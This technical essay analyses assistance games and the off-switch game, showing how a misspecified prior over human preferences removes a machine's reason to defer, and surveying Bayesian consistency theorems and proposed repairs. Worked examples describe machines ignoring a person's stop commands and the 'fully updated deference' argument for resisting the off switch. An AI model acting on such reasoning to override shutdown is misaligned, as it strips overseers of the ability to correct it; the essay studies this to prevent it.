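# Wider priors, open hypothesis spaces and misspecification detection as repairs for assistance games

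## How assistance games produce deference and how a wrong prior removes it

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a machine that works for a person without knowing in advance what the person wants. The person does know, and the machine earns the same reward as the person, so it has an incentive to learn what the person wants by watching what they do. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the model partly in response to an old worry that a capable AI system with a fixed objective will tend to resist being switched off, because it cannot reach the objective while it is off. In an assistance game, the machine is unsure whether its plan is good and the person is better informed, so an instruction to stop is useful evidence about the plan. Deference means letting the person's instructions decide what happens, including an instruction to stop.

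The argument that the machine will defer depends on its starting beliefs. The machine considers a set of possible human preferences, called its hypothesis space, and the probabilities it gives them before seeing any evidence are its prior. The hypotheses that the prior does not rule out form its support (for a continuous prior, the points whose every neighbourhood has positive probability). If the person's true preferences lie outside the support, the model is misspecified. The machine can then be confident and wrong, and can lose its reason to defer. Much of the dispute over assistance games is about whether anyone can write a prior that is sure to avoid misspecification.

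### The parts of the game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Inverse reinforcement learning is an older technique for inferring a reward function from behaviour, and they saw two faults in applying it directly. A machine that adopted the reward it inferred would want coffee for itself after watching a person fetch coffee. The older technique also treats the person as an expert performing alone, which leaves no room for explaining, asking or teaching. Their game has these parts:

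- a set of world states, S;
- one set of actions for the person and another for the machine;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible values of a preference parameter θ, which only the person observes;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
- a prior P₀ over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ that weights later rewards.

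The game starts with a state and θ drawn from P₀. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and then see each other's actions. A solution is a pair of strategies that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards.

In the paper's toy example, a person and a machine make office supplies. A batch of p paperclips and q staples is worth θp + (1 − θ)q, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The machine watches the person make two items, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. If its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, it makes 90 paperclips. If the estimate is below 4/9, it makes 90 staples, and in between it makes 50 of each. The paper uses this example to study teaching, but the example also shows how a hypothesis space limits what the machine can learn. No value of θ describes a person who already has too many office supplies. Whatever that person does, the machine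 can only learn how much they value paperclips relative to staples.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that at least one optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief about θ. That belief then contains everything the machine has learned about the person, so no other part of the strategy can detect an error in it.

### Updating on what the person does

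The machine revises its belief by Bayes' rule. If b(θ) is its current probability for θ and the person takes action a in state s, the new probability is

b′(θ) = b(θ) · P(a | s, θ) / Σ b(θ′) · P(a | s, θ′),

where the sum runs over every θ′ in the hypothesis space. A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, since zero times any likelihood is zero.

The term P(a | s, θ) comes from the human model, the machine's assumption about how preferences produce behaviour. The usual choice is the noisily rational person, whose probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with the action's value:

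P(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)).

Q is the value of the action to a person with preferences θ, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person becomes almost certain to choose the best action. The odds between two actions depend only on the gap in value between them, so people make small mistakes more often than large ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trace this model to work on inverse reinforcement learning by Ramachandran and Amir and by Ziebart and colleagues.

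### Why uncertainty favours deferring

The safety result comes from a much smaller game. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), the machine has one possible action, worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the machine has only a probability distribution over it. The machine can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of zero, or defer by announcing the action and letting the person allow it or press the off switch.

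Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U under the machine's belief. Deferring to a rational person is worth more than that or the same, because such a person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. The payoff is then U or zero, whichever is larger, and its average is E[max(U, 0)]. Since max(U, 0) is never below U and never below zero, deferring is at least as good as acting and at least as good as switching off. The advantage over the better of those two is

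Δ = min{ P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] }.

When the action looks good on average, Δ is the expected harm that the person's veto prevents. When it looks bad on average, Δ is the expected gain from letting the person approve it anyway. Δ is above zero only if the machine assigns positive probability to both U > 0 and U < 0. A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by deferring to a rational person.

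*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example of Russell's in which a digital assistant considers booking an expensive hotel. If the assistant's belief about U is uniform between −40 and 60, booking without asking is worth 10. The person will approve with probability 0.6, and an approved booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the belief is instead uniform between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is better by only 0.5.

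This narrow margin matters because people make mistakes. If the person allows the action with probability π(U), deferring is worth E[π(U) · U], which can fall below the value of acting. Neth calculates that in the second version of the hotel example, the assistant books without asking if the customer's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being wrong, whatever the truth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general trade-off for a bell-shaped belief with mean μ and variance σ²: the advantage of deferring is σ² times the average responsiveness of the person's choice to U, minus |μ| times the probability that the person overrules the machine's best guess. More uncertainty raises the first term, so a confident machine facing an erratic person has little reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool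 should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. In that model, the robot never disables the switch when the person is fully rational, but when the person is boundedly rational, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers need to limit how uncertain the machine is. In simulations for *The Off-Switch Game*, the machine produced the most value when the spread of its belief matched the spread that correct Bayesian reasoning would give. Beyond that point, more uncertainty made the machine more willing to defer but less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

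### A prior that leaves out the truth

Suppose a machine is considering an action worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and the person overseeing it presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Acting without deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the machine defers, the person allows the good action nine times in ten and the bad one once in ten, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.1 × 20 = 4.6. Switching off is worth zero, so the machine defers.

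A machine with a different prior might believe that the action is worth either +4 or +10, with equal probability, when its true value is −20. The machine then expects 7 from acting and 0.9 × 7 = 6.3 from deferring, because under this prior the person's veto can only stop something good. It therefore acts, and the person loses 20. If it had deferred, the expected loss would have been 2. The decision is correct given the machine's beliefs, so a better calculation would not have caught the mistake.

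Evidence does not correct the prior either. Suppose the machine does ask, for some reason outside the calculation, and the person presses stop. A stop would be a mistake under both +4 and +10, with probability 0.1 in each case. Because the likelihoods are equal, the machine's belief does not change, and its expected value for acting is still 7 after a hundred stops. Five stops in a row have a probability of one in 100,000 under either hypothesis and 59% under the truth. But Bayes' rule compares the listed hypotheses only with one another, so evidence that is equally improbable under all of them does not change the posterior.

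The fixed 10% error rate is a simplification, but replacing it with the noisily rational model does not solve the problem. If β is set so that the person errs 10% of the time when +10 is at stake, they err about 29% of the time at +4 and about 1.2% of the time at −20. Deferring is then worth 5.3 under the first prior and 5.9 under the second, while acting is worth −2 and 7, so the machine still defers under the first and acts under the second. Repeated stops do now shift its belief, but towards +4, because mistakes are more common when less is at stake. The machine concludes that the person is nearly indifferent to an action that is worth −20 to them. If the second prior gave −20 some small probability, repeated stops could raise it, though that does not always restore deference.

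Errors of this kind can last. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) considers a robot that follows a person's orders and can do better than the person only by sometimes departing from them. If the robot's model of preferences omits something the person cares about, its probability of taking a suboptimal action stays positive indefinitely.

### Fully updated deference

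A well-known objection to assistance games, called fully updated deference, holds that deference would fade even in a machine that learns well. The machine defers because the person knows something it does not. If it can learn this by watching or asking, it does better to keep running, learn all it can and then act on what it has learned. A machine that foresees this has a reason to resist the off switch now. In the example above, deferring has an expected value of 4.6 under the first prior, but learning U without losing any utility, and then acting or switching off accordingly, would have an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their result treats the off switch as the only source of information about the objective, and that other sources could give the robot a reason to disable the switch, learn, and decide afterwards.

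A machine can stop deferring even when its prior is correct. If it has learned that U = +10, it will act, which yields 10, rather than defer to a person with a 10% error rate, which yields 9 on average, and the person is better off as a result. The same refusal to defer is dangerous if the machine has learned the wrong utility function, as it must if its prior gave the true one a probability of zero. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reproduces an exchange on this problem between Russell and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a long-standing critic of the approach. Russell argued that the machine ends up certain of something terrible only if its designers gave every acceptable utility function a probability of zero. He added that a prior that misses the truth by 0.1% might still deliver 99.9% of the value. Yudkowsky replied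 that a machine stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen well short of certainty, and that any rule people now know how to write would by then have settled far from human values.

Both sides accept that a machine can stop deferring once it has learned enough. They disagree about misspecification, specifically whether a prior that people can actually write will contain the truth or something close enough to it. The objection adds that deference cannot protect against a bad prior, because a machine that has finished learning from one has no remaining reason to let anyone correct that prior.

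### A wrong preference space and a wrong human model

Either input to Bayes' rule, the hypothesis space or the human model, can be wrong. The hypothesis space may lack the true preferences, as in the example with +4 and +10. Even if it includes them, the human model may misdescribe how the person acts on them, so the machine misreads good evidence.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example that isolates the second fault. A person and a robot are building one of two shapes out of blocks, and the robot does not know which. With two blocks already in place, the only right next move for the first shape is to put a block at the side; for the second, putting a block at the side or on top is equally good. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. A robot that models the person as a perfectly rational builder working alone gives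 this move a likelihood of 1 under the first shape and ½ under the second. If it initially gave the first shape probability b, it now gives it 2b/(1 + b). When b is below one third, the result is below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Putting the block on top would not have helped, so no move by the person leads to the right outcome. A second robot assumes that the person picks moves partly to be informative. It treats the same move as an unambiguous signal and builds the right shape from any starting belief that does not rule it out. Both robots have the same hypothesis space and prior, which include the true shape, and they differ only in how they model the person.

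An essay on the forum LessWrong, *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?*, argues that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself, because almost the whole problem lies in how to update it. Behaviour alone does not determine preferences, so some assumption has to connect them. The cooperative game assumes that the person knows their own reward function and pursues it more or less rationally. The claim that the prior hardly matters is too strong, since the +4 and +10 machine fails even though its human model is exactly right. But the essay is correct that a larger hypothesis space does not fix a bad likelihood. Having the machine assume that people never send misleading signals does not solve the problem either because, as Neth objects, so false a picture of human psychology would seriously handicap the machine in many real tasks.

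### The prior in recent formal work

The original games assume that the machine's prior is correct. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chance draws θ from P₀, both players know P₀, and the machine starts with P₀ as its belief, so a θ that the prior rules out has no chance of being the true one. *The Off-Switch Game* likewise sets the robot's initial belief equal to the distribution from which U is drawn, "for now", and leaves misspecification to future work. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) identifies this as the Harsanyi transformation, a standard device in game theory that turns uncertainty about the rules of a game into a random draw from a distribution that the players know.

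Formal work published in July 2026 mostly keeps the assumption. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac write that P₀ is "known to both players" and attribute the convention to the literature. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, also gives the machine private information, such as a warehouse robot's knowledge that a shelf bracket is about to break. That game still starts from a joint prior over what each player privately knows, and the belief that the players compute from public events is common knowledge.

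*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, including Russell, 2026) is an exception. Its assistant has no prior over preferences, which may change from round to round in any sequence fixed before play. The guarantee concerns regret, the shortfall against the best pair of strategies chosen with hindsight. Over many rounds, the average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what that pair would have achieved, and no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better fraction unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The assistant therefore doesn't need correct probabilities, but the set of possible preferences is still finite and fixed in advance. The assistant also relies on seeing the actual reward after every round, which shows it directly when it has done badly. In the off-switch game the machine has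 no such signal, and a single bad action may be decisive.

### Three repairs

Researchers have put forward three kinds of repair for the case where the prior leaves out the truth.

1. Designers can make the prior wider, if necessary with a nonparametric prior, which does not commit to a fixed number of parameters, so that the true preferences are more likely to fall within its support.
2. They can reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which states only that none of the listed hypotheses is true, and can pair it with an open hypothesis space, to which the machine or its users add new candidates during use.
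3. They can have the machine check for error or unfamiliar situations, for instance by estimating how well any of its hypotheses explains what the person just did (its situational confidence), and hand back control when the check fails.

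## Theorems on whether a prior can be sure to contain the true preferences

Any prior that a machine can use is finite in one of several senses. It may be a finite list of hypotheses, which can include a close approximation to every possible utility function, but only over outcomes that the designers thought of. It may instead have finitely many parameters and cover every value of them, but nothing outside the formula that uses them. Or only its description may be finite. A few lines of mathematics can define a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express, but no computer can calculate its probabilities. So no finite prior comes with an unconditional guarantee. Even if a prior covers the truth, the machine may fail to learn it, and if the prior leaves the truth out, the machine usually becomes certain of something else.

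### Zero probability and finite lists

Under Bayes' rule, a whole region of hypotheses that starts at zero stays at zero, just as a single hypothesis does. The posterior probability of a set B of hypotheses is

P(B | data) = ∫_B L(θ) dP(θ) / ∫ L(θ) dP(θ),

where L(θ) is the likelihood of the data under θ and the integrals weight each θ by its prior probability. If B has prior probability zero, the numerator is zero whatever the data. Preferences outside the support have, by definition, a neighbourhood with probability zero, so the machine can never put any belief on hypotheses very close to them either.

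A small positive prior probability does much less harm than a prior probability of zero. A hypothesis that starts at one in ten billion can become as probable as a rival that starts near certainty after 34 observations that each favour it by two to one.

Finite lists work best when the machine knows all n outcomes that could matter and the person's utility for each lies between 0 and 1. Designers can then write a list in which some entry matches the person's utility function to within e on every outcome. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into steps of width 2e, take the midpoint of each step, and list every way of assigning a midpoint to each outcome. The list has (1/(2e))ⁿ entries. With ten outcomes and e = 0.05, there are ten midpoints, so the list has 10¹⁰ entries.

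A machine that acts on a nearby entry loses little. Let u be the true utility function and v an entry within e of it. Let a* be the best action under u, and a the best action under v. An action is a lottery over outcomes, so changing every utility by at most e changes the action's expected utility by at most e. Therefore

E[u | a] ≥ E[v | a] − e ≥ E[v | a*] − e ≥ E[u | a*] − 2e.

The machine loses at most 2e, and it can lose that much. If two outcomes are worth 0.6 and 0.5 and the entry puts both at 0.55, an error of 0.05 on each, the machine may choose the worse one and lose 0.1. Russell suggested that a prior which misses the truth by 0.1% might still deliver 99.9% of the value. This is right to within a factor of two, since the loss is at most 0.2%, provided that the list of ten outcomes is complete and the grid has about 10²⁷ entries.

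The guarantee fails if the list of outcomes is incomplete. Suppose a digital assistant treats "hotel booked" as a single outcome, while its customer values a refundable booking at 1 and a non-refundable one at 0. Any value the assistant assigns to this outcome is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two bookings, however fine its grid of values. Because the assistant is indifferent between the bookings, it may choose the non-refundable one and lose the full 1.

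Complete lists are also very long. Thirty yes-or-no features produce over a billion outcomes, and a grid over those would have more than ten to the power of a billion entries. Designers therefore usually assume a formula, such as a weighted sum of the features. A weighted sum needs only thirty numbers, but it excludes the preferences of anyone who values two features only in combination.

### Priors over infinitely many hypotheses

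If the hypotheses can be put in a list, even an infinite one, a prior can give each of them a positive probability, for example 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1. No prior can do this for a continuum, such as the numbers between 0 and 1. At most two hypotheses can have a probability of 1/2 or more, at most three can have 1/3 or more, and so on. Every hypothesis with a positive probability belongs to at least one of these finite groups, so going through the groups in order lists them all, and no list contains every point of a continuum.

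Designers can ask for full support instead, which means that every neighbourhood of every hypothesis has positive probability. In the office-supplies game, a uniform prior over θ gives probability zero to the exact value 0.7 but 0.02 to the range from 0.69 to 0.71. The posterior probability of that range, or of a much narrower one, can rise towards 1, so the zero on the exact value does no harm. But full support only concerns the space the designers chose, so the uniform prior still leaves out the person who has too many office supplies.

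### Doob's theorem and the question of whose prior

In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved a theorem that comes close to promising that a Bayesian will learn the truth. Suppose that different values of θ produce different distributions of data, a condition that preferences often fail, and that the observations X₁, X₂, … are independent draws from the distribution for the true value θ₀. Then for every neighbourhood B of θ₀,

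P(B | X₁, …, Xₙ) → 1 with probability one,

for all values of θ₀ except those in some set N with P(N) = 0.

The weakness of Doob's theorem is that the prior determines which sets count as negligible. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) repeats the standard criticism that the theorem still holds when the prior puts all its probability on a single point, although the learner fails at every other point. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) makes the same observation about a prior concentrated at zero. The theorem also doesn't help with misspecification, because its "probability one" refers to data generated by the prior's own hypotheses, as Esponda and Pouzo (2026) point out in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*.

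Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considered Doob's result completely satisfactory if nature selects the parameter at random with known probabilities. When the parameter is fixed and the prior is a convenient tool, he wrote, statisticians need to know where the method fails. The original assistance games stipulate that the human's preferences are drawn at random from a known distribution, but a real designer faces fixed preferences and uses the prior as a convenient tool.

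Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that the prior in such an analysis should express the designer's uncertainty. A prior that the designer installs in the machine is part of the machine, and it makes little sense to evaluate the machine by one of its own parts. Some of the designer's uncertainty is ordinary ignorance of the world. The rest is what Marklund et al. call specification uncertainty. The designer could in principle write down exactly what they want but has not had the time, so they do not know what the finished specification would contain.

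Doob's theorem lets a designer be fully confident that the machine will learn the true preferences if every set of preferences with zero probability under the machine's prior also has zero probability under the designer's. This condition requires the designer to be sure already that the true preferences are not missing from the machine's prior. If the designer sees a 5% chance that they lie outside its support, the designer can be at most 95% confident that the machine will learn them, however much data it collects.

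### Schwartz's conditions

Lorraine Schwartz's theorem of 1965 concerns a fixed truth. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much worse a hypothesis P predicts the data than the true distribution P₀ does:

D(P₀ ‖ P) = E[log p₀(X) − log p(X)], with X drawn from P₀.

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the version that Kleijn (2016) states in *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, the posterior probability of a neighbourhood U of the truth tends to 1 if two conditions hold:

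- for every δ > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the set of hypotheses with D(P₀ ‖ P) < δ;
- there are statistical tests that tell P₀ apart from everything outside U, with error rates that shrink to zero. If φₙ is a test's probability of rejecting P₀ after n observations, then E[φₙ] → 0 under P₀, and the largest value of E[1 − φₙ] under any hypothesis outside U also tends to zero.

The posterior converges to the truth if the prior covers hypotheses that predict almost as well as the truth and the data can separate the truth from its rivals. These conditions are not necessary, since Kleijn gives a model in which no prior meets the first and the posterior still converges.

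An example in Schwartz (1965), *On Bayes Procedures*, shows what can happen without the second condition. The parameter θ lies between 1 and 2. Each observation is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 if θ is exactly 1, and between 0 and 2/θ if θ is larger. As θ approaches 2, the second range shrinks towards the first, so θ = 1.999 produces almost the same data as θ = 1. Suppose the true value is 1 and the prior is uniform. The prior has full support, but after n observations the posterior density is proportional to θⁿ, so the estimate goes to 2. Giving θ = 1 itself positive prior probability corrects this.

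In this example the learner's predictions become accurate, but its parameter θ ends up at the far end of the range. If θ were a preference and the data were someone's behaviour, the learner would serve that person badly despite predicting their behaviour accurately.

### Full support without convergence

Freedman proved that when each observation has finitely many possible values, the posterior converges to the truth if and only if the truth lies in the support of the prior. This applies to a machine that repeatedly proposes the same action to a person who can only allow or stop it. If the machine's prior has full support, it will learn how often the person says stop. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) reports the same equivalence for smooth families with finitely many parameters. For a prior on such a family, the only remaining question is whether the family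 contains the truth.

Full support no longer guarantees that the learner converges to the truth when the observations can take infinitely many values, as with a die that has a face for every whole number. Freedman showed that if infinitely many faces have a positive chance of coming up, then for any wrong distribution over the faces, some prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth and still leads the learner to that wrong distribution with probability one. The learner has information about only finitely many faces at any time, so strong prior beliefs about rare faces can outweigh the data. Such failures are also typical in a topological sense, because the combinations of prior and truth for which the learner converges to the truth form a negligible set.

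Good priors for this problem do exist. Stick-breaking, for example, takes a stick of length 1, breaks off a random piece as the probability of the first face, breaks off a random part of the remainder for the second, and so on. With mild restrictions on the breaks, the resulting priors converge to the truth wherever it lies, and Diaconis and Freedman note that such a prior can approximate any other. These results support using a nonparametric prior, provided that someone has proved convergence for that particular prior.

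Adding hypotheses to a prior can stop its posterior from converging to the truth. *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case* (Freedman and Diaconis, 1983) shows that this can happen when a single extra distribution is mixed into a prior whose posterior converges whatever the truth is, even though the mixture rules out nothing that the original prior allowed. Mixing finitely many priors is safe if each of them meets that condition, but a prior that puts all its probability on one distribution does not.

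Some statisticians replied that nobody would use priors like Freedman's, so Diaconis and Freedman built an example from priors that practising Bayesians had proposed. The task is to find the centre θ of a set of measurements when the distribution of the measurement errors is also unknown. The prior for θ is normal, and the prior for the error distribution is a flexible Dirichlet prior built around the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For some smooth, symmetric error distributions with three peaks, the ordinary mean or median would find the true centre, but the Bayesian estimate settles at a fixed distance from it, on either side with a probability near one half.

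An assistance game has a similar structure if θ is what the person wants and the errors are the ways their behaviour departs from it. A flexible prior over human error could then mislead a machine about the person's goal, even if that prior and the prior over goals each looked harmless separately.

All these theorems assume that the data do not depend on what the learner does. Kaji, Kandori and Yamamoto (2026) drop that assumption in *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part I*. Their decision maker chooses x, observes y = α + βx plus noise, and updates a full-support prior over α and β using a correct model. If its choices vary smoothly with its beliefs and respond to changes in the estimated β that the data at the current choice cannot detect, it has zero probability of fully learning the truth. As its beliefs settle, so do its choices, and choices that barely vary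 reveal little about β.

For example, suppose an advertiser who spends x sells x on average, so that α = 0 and β = 1, and that the campaign costs x²/2. The best choice is x = 1, for a profit of 0.5. An advertiser who believes that α = 0.25 and β = 0.5 will choose x = 0.5 and expect sales of 0.5. That is also the true average, so the results never contradict the belief, and the profit stays at 0.375.

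Kaji and colleagues apply their result to AI agents that maximise a per-period objective. The theorem does not directly cover an ideal player in an assistance game, because such a player looks ahead and values information. But a deployed assistant that optimises each task separately is much closer to their model.

### Priors over programs

The most ambitious way to widen a prior is to include every computable hypothesis. Programs form a list, so designers can give the i-th program a weight of 2⁻ⁱ, discard every program that gives no output on some input, and rescale the remaining weights to add up to 1. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) uses this construction as an example. The result is a universal prior, which gives positive probability to every computable environment, including any person whose behaviour a program could reproduce. A universal prior over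 utility functions would contain an arbitrarily close approximation to every utility function on a finite list of outcomes, because a program can print any finite list of fractions.

No machine can calculate this prior, because discarding the programs that fail to answer would require solving the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Any prior that a machine can calculate gives probability zero to some person whose responses a program could compute. Suppose that such a prior predicts whether a person will allow or stop each of a series of proposals, and that the person always gives a response to which the prior assigned a probability of at most 0.6. At least one of the two responses always qualifies, and a program can find it by running the prior. After n proposals, the prior's probability for this person's first n responses is at most 0.6ⁿ, which tends to zero. If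 the prior had given this person a positive weight w, that probability could never have fallen below w, so the weight must be zero.

A prior with a finite description can be computable or cover every computable hypothesis, but not both. The case of people who systematically defy a machine's predictions is enough to prove this, although it is contrived.

Such wide coverage also creates a problem for decisions. De Blanc considers an agent whose prior gives every computable environment a positive probability, with a lower bound that a program can calculate, and whose utility depends on everything it will ever perceive. If utility has no upper limit, and a program can find outcomes above any given level, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined. This happens because short programs can describe enormous payoffs, so the payoffs grow faster than the probabilities shrink.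 As a simplified example, a hypothesis k with probability 2⁻ᵏ and payoff 4ᵏ contributes 2ᵏ to the expected utility, and the sum over all k grows without limit. Such a machine could not compare E[U] with E[max(U, 0)], so the argument for leaving the off switch alone would not apply. Restricting utilities to a fixed range, as the grid argument does, removes the problem.

### When the person also models the machine

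Coverage is harder still if the person reasons about the machine. Suppose a machine's hypothesis space contains people who ignore the machine and people who expect a machine built for the first group. The machine's best strategy for this mixture may be one that neither group expects. A person who expects it will behave in a way the machine has not considered, and adding that person to the hypothesis space can change the machine's best strategy again.

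In game theory, a player's prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability to the strategy that the other player actually uses. In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (1993), Kalai and Lehrer proved that if every player in a repeated game has such a prior, the players learn to predict one another and their play approaches an equilibrium. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to priors over that class. The class of all computable strategies lacks this property because the best response to a universal prior is generally not computable.

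In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found a class that does work. It contains every computable strategy and the best responses to a broad family of priors over the class. Their construction relies on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. A computer can approximate the oracle ever more closely but cannot compute how close the approximation is. Even in this setting, a player that maximises expected utility may never learn to act well in an unknown environment. Players do approach equilibrium if they regularly pick a hypothesis at random from their posterior and act on it.

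The original assistance games avoid the regress by assuming that both players know the same prior and use a pair of strategies that is optimal for it. With a real person, the machine's prior needs a grain of truth about that person's beliefs about the machine as well as about their preferences.

### Convergence to the closest wrong hypothesis

If the truth lies outside the prior's support, updating still tends to produce confidence. In 1966 Robert Berk proved that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. The proofs require some regularity conditions. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples in which positive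 prior probability near the closest hypothesis is not enough to guarantee this concentration.

Esponda and Pouzo state how fast this happens. If every hypothesis in a set C predicts worse than the best available one by at least ρ nats per observation, the posterior probability of C after t observations is at most about

L · e^(−ρt),

where L is a constant that depends on the prior. Suppose that two false hypotheses start with equal probability and that one is closer to the truth by 0.05 nats per observation. Each observation multiplies the odds in its favour by about 1.05 on average. After 200 typical observations the odds are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1, and after 400 they are nearly 500 million to 1.

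A hypothesis can be favoured by odds this large and still fit the evidence badly. The machine from the earlier example believes that an action is worth +4 or +10 when it is really worth −20. If it uses the noisily rational human model, ten stops in a row move its odds from even to about 47,000 to 1 in favour of +4. Yet if the action were worth +4, ten stops in a row would have a probability of only about one in 210,000.

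"Closest" here means best at predicting behaviour, which limits the grid argument. The true utility function is almost never exactly on the grid, so a machine with a grid prior is slightly misspecified. It will settle on the entry that best predicts what the person does, which need not be the entry closest to the person's utilities. The bound of 2e applies to a machine that acts on a nearby entry, but the argument does not ensure that this machine will find one.

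A posterior can still have a defensible meaning when every hypothesis is false. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes it as the distribution that best trades off fit to the data, measured by log-likelihood, against closeness to the prior. The posterior remains valid for anyone who accepts that trade-off as the standard for a good belief. Tempered updating gives the data less weight in the trade-off, so confidence grows more slowly.

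### When the convergence is fragile

Berk's theorem says that a learner's beliefs concentrate on the set of best-fitting hypotheses, but not how they are divided within that set if several tie. Esponda and Pouzo give the example of a fair coin and a learner who considers only a 25% and a 75% chance of heads, which are equally far from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. Starting from even odds, a lead of five heads therefore makes them 243 to 1. The lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the learner swings for ever between near-certainty of one false hypothesis and near-certainty of the other.

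With a continuum of hypotheses, a tie can have a winner. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, considers a worker who wants to explain an unsuccessful career by her ability q and her circumstances c, both between 0 and 1. The divergence of each explanation from the truth is

K(q, c) = ½ q² [(c − d)² + (q − c)²],

where d is a constant between 0 and 1. The data fit perfectly if her ability is zero, whatever her circumstances. They fit equally well if q and c both equal d, in which case she is able and her circumstances exactly cancel her ability out. The posterior comes to favour zero ability. That explanation leaves c free, so far more of its neighbouring hypotheses fit almost as well, and the odds in its favour grow roughly with the square root of the number of observations.

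Jin also shows that an arbitrarily small misspecification can change which explanation wins. The advantage of zero ability grows with the square root of the number of observations, but an advantage in fit grows exponentially. After 10,000 observations, the square root favors zero ability by odds of the order of 100 to 1. If a slight error in the model made the other explanation fit better by 0.001 nats per observation, that would favor the other explanation by about 22,000 to 1. A designer who knew that a model was almost right would still not know which conclusion it would reach.

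Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson (2026), in *True and Pseudo-True Parameters*, ask when a Bayesian who admits that the model may be wrong would still become certain of the best-fitting value. In a simple case that their setting covers, two ways of measuring how much a person values something give exactly 1 and 3, with no sampling error, but the model requires both to equal θ. The best-fitting value is 2. A Bayesian becomes certain of 2 in the limit of priors under which the model's errors are almost surely tiny and the probability of an error falls very quickly with its size. If the prior also includes a small fixed chance that the errors come from a broad distribution, the certainty disappears whenever the data contradict the model, as they do here. Priors under which the probability falls more slowly can also remove the certainty.

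Andrews and colleagues also derive an interval with the right average coverage under every prior in the class they study, which treats errors in all directions alike. In this example, the 95% interval for θ is 2 ± 12.7, and it would be wider if the two measurements disagreed more. Allowing for error in the model therefore removes the false certainty, but with only two measurements the machine can infer very little about what the person wants.

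## Arguments that containing the true preferences is not enough

A machine whose prior gives some probability to what the person really wants may still refuse to defer, or may defer too late. The true preferences may start with too little probability to affect its first decisions, or the person's behaviour may fit other preferences just as well. If its model of human behaviour is wrong, good evidence can lead it to lower the probability of the true preferences. Some people may also have no single utility function for a prior to contain.

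### How much probability the truth needs

The machine that believed an action was worth +4 or +10 kept acting because it gave the true value, −20, a probability of zero. Suppose its designers now give −20 a probability p and split the rest equally between +4 and +10. The person still presses the wrong button 10% of the time. Acting without asking is worth 7(1 − p) − 20p and deferring is worth 6.3(1 − p) − 2p, so deferring is better only if

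18p > 0.7(1 − p), which means p > 0.7/18.7, or about 3.7%.

At p = 1%, acting is worth 6.73 and deferring is worth 6.22, so the machine acts without asking. If the person then presses stop, p rises to 8.3%, because a stop is nine times as likely when the action is bad. Continuing is still worth 4.75 and complying is worth zero, so the machine ignores the stop. A second stop raises p to 45%, which lowers the value of continuing to −5.15, so the machine complies.

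This is much better than the original machine. Even if p starts at one in a billion, the machine complies after nine stops. But the person may not have nine chances to stop it. If the first action does the damage, the person has lost 20 before the machine complies.

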